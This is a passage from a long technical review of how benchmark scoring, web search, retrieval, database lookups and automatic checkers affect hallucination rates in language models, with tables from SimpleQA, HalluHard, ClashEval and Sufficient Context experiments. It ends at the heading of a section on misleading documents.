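The expected score from guessing is above zero only if *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues call this threshold *t*. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

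They propose "open rubric" scoring, which states the penalty for errors in the question so that the model can adjust to it. This can change how models rank, as it did for two small OpenAI models on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it usually abstained. o4-mini therefore ranked higher on accuracy, despite making almost four times as many errors. When both models' prompts stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini also guessed and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

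The main experiment, from February 2026, used the same questions and four larger models, all of which now have successors. Kalai and colleagues wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. When the stated penalty is zero, the model instead picks the better answer.

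Each cell in the table gives the result without the safeguard, then with it. The number of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the published score at penalty 1.

| Model | Right per 100, no penalty stated | Wrong per 100, no penalty stated | Score, stated penalty 0 | Score, stated penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
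| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When no penalty was stated, the safeguard removed 32 of Grok 4's 47 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it also removed 13 right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it. The safeguard improved every model's score when the penalty was stated, including at penalties of 3 and 9.

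At those two higher penalties, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain every time. A negative score means that the share of attempted answers that were right fell below the threshold, which is 75% at a penalty of 3 and 90% at a penalty of 9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

This is good evidence that the choice of score affects which methods look worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that scoring makes hallucinations persist, because Kalai and colleagues did not train any model on the new scores to see whether it would guess less. They also concede that users rarely state a penalty in their prompts, so a model that abstains well under a stated rule may not do so in ordinary use.

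### Why search leaves the incentive in place

Search raises the chance of being right on many questions, but it does not change the threshold. In the 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues point out that a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards guessing whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the same research, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some answers, such as a private person's unlisted birthday, cannot be found.

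A hypothetical example shows both effects. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40, with a 10% chance of being right each time. On average, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong. With search, it knows the answers to 90 and guesses the other 10, so it averages 91 right and 9 wrong. Search therefore removes three quarters of the errors. If the model also abstained on the last 10 questions instead of guessing, it would make no errors, but its accuracy would fall from 91% to 90%. If each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted three, the model with search would score 64 by guessing and 90 by abstaining.

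Theory predicts that search makes models more accurate when it can find the answer, and that models trained to maximize accuracy will keep guessing when it can't. Search also does little for errors that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

### What a lookup adds

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare storing facts in the weights with looking them up. Each of their facts has a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each can take at most 2^(bP) different forms, and it needs a different form for every possible set of facts. This gives a minimum size for a model that memorizes them all:

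**P ≥ (number of names / b) × sum over attributes of log₂(number of possible values)**

In experiments by Houliston and colleagues, the four attributes could take 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 values, or 31.2 bits per person. They cite evidence that models store about 2 bits per parameter in practice. At that rate, each person would take up about 15.6 parameters, or 3.9 per fact. Small models that they trained from scratch needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact to recall at least 95% of the facts. The models needed fewer parameters per fact when the facts followed a pattern, for example when relatives shared an address.

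A model that can query a database escapes this limit. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer (the standard design for language models) with at most eight layers can look up any number of facts. It identifies which attribute the question is about, copies the name into a query, and copies the returned value into its answer. The required size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of names or values.

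The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training will produce it. In the experiments, models with a database still memorized the facts when there were fewer than about 1,000, and did badly when given a new database. With more facts, they learned to write queries and no longer needed more parameters to handle additional facts. Houliston and colleagues also taught facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorizing many facts lowered these models' scores on a general language test, especially for the smaller ones, while learning to query left the scores almost unchanged.

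All of this assumes that the database returns the right value for every well-formed query. If it does, lookups make the model more accurate and easier to check. But that accuracy comes from the database. If 5% of the entries are wrong, a model that queries the database flawlessly will still state those wrong values as fact.

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, allow for a retriever that makes mistakes. They run a RAG system on a sample of questions, score its errors, and calculate an upper limit on its risk that holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 90%. They then prove that this limit is probably lower with retrieval than without, under these conditions:

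- On average, the retriever rates matching examples above non-matching ones, and its ratings do not vary too much.
- The collection is large and has enough examples for every possible answer.
- The model pays at least some attention to matching examples and predicts better than chance without them.

The requirement on the retriever is stronger than it sounds, because in a large enough collection it implies that about 90% of the retrieved examples match the question. A matching example also has the same correct output as the question, so the proof does not cover relevant pages that contain false information. Even with a very large collection, the proof leaves a chance of up to 25/(16*n*) that retrieval fails to lower the limit, where *n* is the number of retrieved examples. With 15 examples this is about 10%, and with one example the proof guarantees nothing. The proof also treats the model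 as a single layer and each example as a single token, which is much simpler than a modern assistant reading web pages.

Kang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, on four text-generation datasets, and found that all four retrievers lowered the limit on risk. But they defined risk as 1 minus ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference text. If the reference is "The company opened in Oslo in 1987" and the model writes 1978, six of the seven words match and the risk is only 0.14. The tests therefore support the claim that retrieval brings the output closer to a reference, but they do not measure factual accuracy.

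Neither proof covers sources that contradict one another, which Hu and colleagues found to be the main difficulty for the best search systems. The theorems show that good retrieval can make a model more accurate, but not how often real retrieval is good enough.

### What a checker adds

A checker can improve a system without improving the model inside it. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and a checker passes all of the right answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones. Out of all answers, a share *p* is right and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)*b* is wrong and passes. The share of released answers that are right is therefore:

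**precision = p / (p + (1 − p)b)**

With *p* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.05, precision is 0.6/0.62, or 96.8%. Of 100 answers, the system releases 60 right ones and 2 wrong ones, and withholds the other 38. The model still gets 40 questions wrong, but only 2 of those errors reach anyone. Precision also depends on how hard the questions are. If the model is right only 10% of the time, the same checker gives a precision of 69%.

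So far the checker only limits harm, since the number of right answers has not changed. Letting the model try again after a rejection can make the system far more accurate without changing the model. If each attempt has the same independent 60% chance of being right, up to three attempts per question yield about 91 right answers and 3 wrong ones per 100 questions.

Retries help much less if the model fails on the same questions every time. Suppose it always gets the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong. Allowing three attempts then yields no more right answers, but it gives the checker three chances to accept a wrong answer to each of the 40 questions, and it does so for about 6 of them. With 20 attempts at one of these questions, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer is 64%. A system that makes many attempts therefore needs a checker with a very small *b*.

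When a tool does the checking, the model also doesn't have to learn how to do it. *T1* (2025) analyses the task of judging whether *a* + *b* = *c* for numbers below some limit *M*. Without a tool, the amount of training data the model has to memorize grows at least in proportion to *M*³. With a tool that checks the sum, the model doesn't have to memorize any of it.

For the machine-checked mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026, *b* is near zero because a false proof can pass only through a bug in the proof checker. A system can make thousands of attempts at a theorem and discard every failure, since it needs only one success. The checker thus makes it possible to get reliable results on this kind of question from a model that is usually wrong.

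The guarantee covers only the formal statement, and the checker can't test whether that statement matches what someone intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. A correct formal version is that for every number *N* there is a prime *p* such that *p* is greater than *N* and *p* + 2 is prime. Someone might mistakenly write the condition as "if *p* is greater than *N*, then *p* + 2 is prime". The prime 3 would then satisfy it for every *N*, because 5 is prime. A checker would accept this one-line proof, even though it doesn't show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

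Misstated theorems can be overrepresented among the accepted proofs because they may be much easier to prove. Suppose 5 of 100 formal statements misstate the original question and the model proves all 5, but it proves only 19 of the 95 correct ones. Then 5 of the 24 accepted proofs, or 21%, prove the wrong theorem, even though the checker has made no mistake. To catch these errors, a person who understands the problem has to compare the formal statement with the original question. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

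## Experiments that switch search on and off

When a model answers the same questions with and without a search tool, its weights stay the same, so apart from chance, any difference comes from the tool and how the model uses it. In most of these tests, search reduces errors. The reduction ranges from nearly 90% to nothing, depending on what the model has to find and what the researchers count as an error.

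### Short questions

The largest gain is on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short questions with one fixed answer each. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on safety and other tests published with the model, says that GPT-5-thinking got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong without web access, and left about 5% unanswered. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model can get 95.1% right with search. If the two runs are comparable, search reduced wrong answers from 40% to at most 5%.

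OpenAI's report confirms the no-search figures but includes no SimpleQA run with search. Fan and colleagues give no source for the 95.1% and don't describe the run, so it is unclear whether both runs used the same questions, settings and grader. Such details can move a score by several points. For example, GPT-4o got 38.2% without search in results that *Open Deep Search* (2025) cites, but 44% in OpenAI's later report. Differences of that size are too small to explain a gap of 40 points, and other systems also score far higher with search. Fan and colleagues report 90% for a search version of GPT-4o, and the open-source search agents in *Open Deep Search* reached 88.3%.

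SimpleQA suits search unusually well because every answer has a supporting web page and the designers removed the questions that were easiest to answer from memory. Search helped less on the fast-changing facts that Hu and colleagues tested, raising GPT-5.4's accuracy by 21.5 points.

A model with search can also score higher by finding a test's answers online. *BeyondBench* (2025) gave GPT-5 web search on public benchmarks and on newly generated reasoning problems, such as Sudoku puzzles. Its results improved by 16% to 17% on the public benchmarks, whose questions are online, but by only 1.5% on the new problems. This is partly because no web page has the solution to a newly generated puzzle. But some of the gain on public benchmarks may come from pages that give the benchmark's answers. The same could have happened with SimpleQA, which OpenAI published with its answers.

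SimpleQA is no longer useful for comparing the best search systems, because its faulty questions limit scores to about 97%, and 95.1% is already close to that limit.

### Long answers

OpenAI's GPT-5 report directly compares long answers written with and without browsing. The prompts come from LongFact, which asks about broad concepts or specific things such as people and places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI's o3 model lists the factual claims in each response, then uses its own browsing tool to check them in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong in the runs without browsing and in those with it.

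| Wrong claims, without → with search | Broad concepts | Specific things | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |

Search helped most with biographies, which are full of dates, places and job titles. For both o3 and GPT-5-thinking, it removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies, but only 24% to 43% of those on the other prompts. On broad concepts, o4-mini had a slightly higher error rate with search. That increase may not be meaningful, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a separate run, at high reasoning effort, in which the same model got 3.0% of these claims wrong without search.

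On all three sets of prompts, GPT-5-thinking made fewer errors without search than o3 made with it. GPT-5-thinking with search did best. So for subjects that the web covers thoroughly, better training can improve accuracy more than search does.

OpenAI also graded the two conditions differently. When browsing was off, it told the grader to ignore claims about what is available on the web, such as a statement that there is no reliable information online about a person. A model that can't search has no basis for such claims, and some are presumably false. Ignoring them would make the model without search look slightly better, so the table may understate the benefit of search. A model could also lower its error rate by saying less, as with FActScore's own score.

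Error rates were higher on real ChatGPT conversations. With browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses had at least one major error, compared with 12.7% and 22.0% for o3. GPT-5-thinking's error rate per claim was more than four times as high as on the public prompts with search, but the grading was different. People who checked the grader's verdicts agreed with only 75% of them, although OpenAI's review of the disagreements mostly favoured the grader. OpenAI didn't repeat the test without browsing, so these figures don't show how much search helped with the questions people actually ask.

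Some of OpenAI's later reports compare a new model with its predecessor instead of switching search off. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that, with a search tool available, responses with errors were 30% less common for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1. According to press coverage of OpenAI's documentation, relayed in the blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, and a lower rate with browsing.

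OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged error much less often. OpenAI selected these conversations for their errors and reports no run without search, so the results show progress between models but not the effect of grounding.

### HalluHard

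Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to be difficult even for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The legal questions come mostly from an earlier study of AI legal research tools. A model generated the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. The medical questions come from published guidelines, and the programming questions ask for software in Python, R, Scala or Elixir, such as five Scala libraries that do a particular job.

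Each question starts a conversation of three turns, in which another language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the model must back up its factual claims with citations in the text. The judge, which is also built from language models, then works as follows:

1. It extracts single claims from the response, each with the source that the response cites for it.
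2. It searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds, typically opening up to two web pages and one PDF in each.
3. It picks out the passages most relevant to the claim, about 1,500 words at most.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists and matches the details given, and whether the source fully supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. For example, one response cited the SimpleQA paper to say that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real, but the benchmark's designers wanted answers that do not change, so the claim failed. Expressing uncertainty does not count as a hallucination.

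For programming, the judge instead checks for packages, imports and functions that do not exist, and one invented item fails the whole response.

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search, using the providers' default settings. Both have since been replaced.

| Hallucination rate, without → with search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
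| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and lowered it by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The averages give each field equal weight, although the programming rate is a share of responses and the others are shares of claims.

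The rate rose in two cases, for Opus in programming and for GPT-5.2-thinking in law. Neither rise is good evidence that search does harm. If claims or responses were independent, two identical runs of this size would differ by chance by up to about 3.5 points in law and 5 points in programming, 95% of the time. The true margins are wider, because errors tend to cluster within a conversation. About two thirds of Opus's rise came from Elixir, the least common of the four languages, while its rate for R did not change. And when Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.2 in law without search, the rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. A two-point rise is small by comparison. Still, search is supposed to reduce errors, and the data show no benefit from it in these two cases.

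Search cut Opus's rate in law by about a quarter and halved GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in programming, so the field alone doesn't explain either failure. The difference could come from the models or from the search tools their developers supply, and this experiment can't separate the two.

On HalluHard, search reduced hallucinations more than a newer model or more reasoning did. Turning on thinking lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, and adding search lowered it further to 38.2%. Without search, moving from GPT-5-thinking to GPT-5.2-thinking lowered the rate from 64.8% to 53.8%. But on OpenAI's long-answer prompts, the newer model gained more from its training than the older one did from search. One likely reason is that LongFact and FActScore mostly cover well-known subjects, while HalluHard asks for details of specialist documents and for citations that few models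 can reproduce from memory.

GPT-5 is still unreliable when it cites from memory. Without internet access, it got 39% of its citations wrong, about half as many as GPT-4o, according to the researcher Akari Asai in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, a news article reposted by HumanProgress.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. With search, the share of claims that had a non-existent or incorrect reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

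These categories overlap, because a claim with an invented reference has nothing to support it. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails, so subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but misreport its contents.

| Research questions, share of claims | Faulty reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
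|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, search removed most of the faulty references but hardly changed the share of claims that misreport a real source. For Opus, search halved that share as well. Finding the right document and describing it correctly are evidently separate tasks, and search mainly helps with the first. Search results show a document's title and author, but the details are in the full text.

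Fan and colleagues note that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. A model may then have only a title and a short extract, and fills in the rest. They also found that Claude Opus cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often cited research papers, which probably explains much of the difference between the two models. Opus's advantage may therefore come partly from citing pages that are easier to read and easier for the judge to check.

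Search reduced the number of hallucinations, but it also made the remaining ones look more trustworthy and harder for a reader to catch, because more of them came with a correct reference. Among GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinated claims, the share with a correct reference rose from 63% without search to 88% with it. For Opus, it rose from 54% to 76%. A reader can spot an invented reference by looking it up, but has to read the paper to find out that a claim misreports it.

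### How far to trust the HalluHard figures

HalluHard measures groundedness, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims are false. A true statement fails if the model attributes it to the wrong paper, or if the source supports only part of it. On legal questions, the grader is instructed to fail a citation for a single wrong detail, such as the year or page number. A model that has to cite from memory will make many such mistakes even when it knows the subject well. Some of the improvement with search therefore comes from more accurate citation, and the experiment can't show how much comes from better knowledge.

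The judge is more reliable on references than on content. To test it, two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The judge's verdicts matched their joint verdicts on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content decisions. The two postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions, which suggests that some cases are hard for anyone. SAFE, the older method that uses only short extracts from search results, matched the postgraduates' verdicts on 81.8%.

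Random mistakes by the judge would shrink the measured effect of search, because they make good and bad claims score more alike. Systematic mistakes could distort the effect in either direction. The judge reads at most about 1,500 words of evidence, so it may miss a supporting sentence deep in a long paper and mark a correct claim as unsupported. This would lower GPT-5.2-thinking's score more than Opus's, because GPT-5.2-thinking cites more papers. The judge also could not open the links from Gemini's search tool, so Fan and colleagues tested Gemini only without search.

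To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each of the three fields with citations, and judged five randomly chosen claims per response. That gives at most 1,500 claims per field for each model, enough to detect the large drops in research and medicine. They argue that judging a fixed number of claims stops models from benefiting by writing less. It also keeps long answers from dominating the results, but the score still doesn't reflect how many useful claims an answer contains.

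In all three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose over the three turns of conversation, a problem that single questions miss. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which stay in the conversation history. Without search, GPT-5.2 in its non-thinking mode repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first answers to research questions, while Opus repeated 10 of 256. In programming, hallucinations became less common in later turns, as the conversations moved from building something to fixing a particular function.

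Fan and colleagues separately tested models on 350 short questions about obscure real things and invented ones. Models often abstained when asked about a painting or paper that did not exist, but were more likely to give a false answer about a real work by a little-known artist or a paper with few citations. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains enough about a real but obscure item to prompt a guess, but not enough to produce a correct answer. In such cases, a model may not search when it needs to.

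### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Search might help because a fact is missing from the weights, or because the fact is there and the model can't recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these causes for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They used facts that do not change over time and filtered out those that a model could easily guess.

To test whether a model has stored a fact, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the researchers give it the original article text up to the point where the answer would appear. In one version of the test, the model completes the sentence, and in the other it answers a question placed after the text. It answers eight times, without thinking first, and the fact counts as stored if more than half of the gradable answers in either version are correct.

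To test recall, the researchers remove the article and ask the model four questions. In two of them, worded differently, they ask where Oasis played its first gig, and in the other two they ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. To pass, the model must answer each question correctly in more than half of its attempts. The researchers run the test with and without thinking (intermediate reasoning steps).

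*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) tested 13 models and graded about 4.5 million responses. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. Smaller models more often lacked the facts altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor inferred fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

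Recall is worst for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| Source of the fact | Stored | Recalled without thinking, if stored | Gain in recall from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 11.3 points |
| Least visited pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 20.1 points |

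Of 100 facts from the least visited pages, the model had not stored about 5 or 6. It had stored another 35 but could not recall them without thinking, so on this measure failed recall was about six times as common as missing knowledge.

Recall also depends on whether a question follows the order of the original text. GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed that order, but 74% when the question reversed it. In a multiple-choice test, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. The models could often recognize an answer they failed to produce.

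Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from how they are defined. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two storage tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four recall tests. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would pass at least one storage test 99% of the time but all four recall tests only 66% of the time, even though recall was no harder than storage. The real effect must be smaller, because a model that fails one question about a fact will usually fail the others too. GPT-5 also missed about 17% of its stored facts on the questions that followed the original order, where it had to pass only two tests. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size depends on how strict the tests are.

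Another objection is that a model may pass the storage test by guessing from the article text, which is typically about 100 words long. The filtering makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The effect of thinking is better evidence that the stored and unstored facts differ. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and no more than about 20% of those they had not stored. If most of the "stored" facts had been lucky guesses, these recovery rates should have been closer.

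Calderon and colleagues did not test search, but their results suggest that it does more than supply missing information. For older public facts, search often gives the model information that it already has but can't recall. The model can read the answer on a page instead of recalling it, and the multiple-choice results suggest that it may recognize the right answer when it sees it. Recognition could also help the model choose between conflicting pages, although misleading pages can still cause it to answer incorrectly.

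If a model isn't allowed to think in either condition, some of the gain from search may be on facts it could have recalled with more computation. OpenAI's SimpleQA result and the HalluHard result for GPT-5.2-thinking avoid this problem because both models could already think without search. Their large gains from search must come from facts that thinking could not recover. These results can't show how many of those facts were missing from the weights. The figure of 95% to 98% doesn't answer that question either, because it comes only from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data. Details in a rarely cited paper or a local court ruling may never have been stored.

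## Experiments that vary what is retrieved

Researchers can separate the quality of retrieved documents from the model's use of them by choosing the documents instead of leaving the choice to a live search engine. A test that only switches search on and off can't separate the two. Researchers give a model the same question with a correct passage, a false one or one that lacks the answer, and compare the results. Good documents can bring a model close to perfect accuracy, and bad ones can make it far less accurate than it would be with no documents.

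### Memory against documents

When a model's parametric knowledge disagrees with a document, the model can keep its own wrong answer although the document is right, or copy the document's wrong answer although its own was right. *ClashEval* (2024) measured how often models of that time made each mistake, using questions for which only the model's own answer or only the document was correct.

| Model | Kept a wrong memory when the document was right | Copied a wrong document when its memory was right |
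|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 7.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 62.6% |

All five models copied false documents far more often than they ignored correct ones. Copying still improves accuracy if most documents are right. At these rates, GPT-4o would be more accurate with documents than from memory unless the document was wrong in more than 57% of the cases where the two disagreed and one was right. For Claude Opus, which copied less often, the limit is 68%.

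How often a model copies a false passage also depends on how the researchers write it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier studies that seemed to contradict each other. In a 2021 study, researchers replaced the answer in a real passage with another name, and the models still answered from memory about 47% of the time. In a 2024 study, researchers used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and the models followed them about 96% of the time. Swapping a single name leaves the rest of the passage describing the original person, which may help the model detect that the name is wrong. The models in the two studies also came from different generations, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

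Jeripity Venkata then tested newer models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. A single sentence before each question stated a wrong answer. The table gives the share of questions on which the model adopted that answer.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| False sentence, then the question | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Model answers first, then sees the false sentence | 84.0% | 85.1% |
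| Instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The last two rows come from a subset of 100 questions. Without the sentence, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the full set correctly, so in many cases it just replaced one wrong answer with another. But it also abandoned correct answers. In a variant where the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, the model switched to the false name on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly.

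These models can evidently resist a false document, but by default they follow it. That is often reasonable, since a user who puts a sentence before a question may want the model to rely on it. Telling a model to use its own knowledge isn't a general solution. Jeripity Venkata supplied only false sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same instruction would make a model ignore correct documents.

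Models that had already committed to an answer were less likely to change it when the fact was well known. GPT-5.5 switched answers on 94.6% of questions about the least visited Wikipedia subjects but on 71.0% of those about the most visited. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that whether a fact changes or is disputed predicted resistance to a document better than the fact's popularity did. This is unfortunate because models most need a current document when a fact has changed since training.

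Models can also overlook a decisive fact in the user's own prompt, so having the necessary information in the input does not guarantee a correct answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, and with tools switched off, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers attribute such errors to common associations in training text, such as short distances with walking. They wrote the questions to provoke this mistake, so the rates don't apply to ordinary prompts.

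### Documents that lack the answer

Retrieval often returns passages that are on the right subject but do not answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Sufficient Context*, using models that are now well out of date. They call a set of documents sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

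The definition does not require the answer to be correct, so a document that clearly states a falsehood counts as sufficient. Software can therefore apply the label without knowing the right answer. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example, and its labels matched human ones on 93% of 115 difficult cases. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%.

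They also report how five models answered these 115 questions, 63 with sufficient documents and 52 with insufficient ones. People rather than software assigned the labels in this table.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
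| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

With insufficient documents, the models abstained on at least half of the questions but still answered 15% to 40% incorrectly. Better retrieval would prevent some of these errors, but not those in the third column, where the documents were already sufficient. The two groups contain different questions, which may account for some of the difference in results.

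The study's tables give an error rate without documents only for Mistral 7B, a small model. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, documents raised the model's share of right answers from 6.6% to 28.8%. Its wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%, while its abstentions dropped from 29.8% to 11.8%. On HotpotQA, a set based on Wikipedia, wrong answers fell further, from 60.4% to 44.2%, and right answers rose from 32% to 46.6%.

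Larger models also abstained less once they had documents. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. A fall is desirable when the documents supply the answers. Gemini's 100%, for instance, comes from questions whose answers change over time, which a model without documents has good reason to decline. But the models also answered many questions that the documents did not contain enough information to answer. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context, even an unhelpful one, may make a model more confident.

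Making the model abstain whenever the documents are insufficient would discard many right answers. On the larger question sets, the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time even with insufficient documents. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training or guessed it, as on a yes-or-no question. In other cases the documents supplied part of the information and the model's training supplied the rest. For example, a passage named the actress in a film, and the model had learned in training which role she had played in a television series.

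Joren and colleagues therefore combined the model's own estimate that its answer was correct with an automatic label for whether the documents were sufficient. A simple statistical model used both to predict which answers were wrong, and the system withheld answers whose predicted risk of error was above a chosen level. Compared with using the model's estimate alone, this raised accuracy among the answered questions by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was just over 5 points when the system answered about 70% of the questions, or three or four fewer wrong answers per 100 questions asked. The label added nothing for Gemma on Musique, where few of the model's answers were right.

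Training the model to abstain worked worse. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 Musique examples, using "I don't know" as the answer to 400 questions that had insufficient documents. The trained model abstained on only 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8%, and gave wrong answers to 74.8%. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) points out that if the examples with sufficient documents come from one collection of questions and those with insufficient documents from another, a model may learn to recognize the collection instead of checking the documents. In tests on four small models, training on both kinds of documents for the same question usually gave the best results.

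### Documents that mislead

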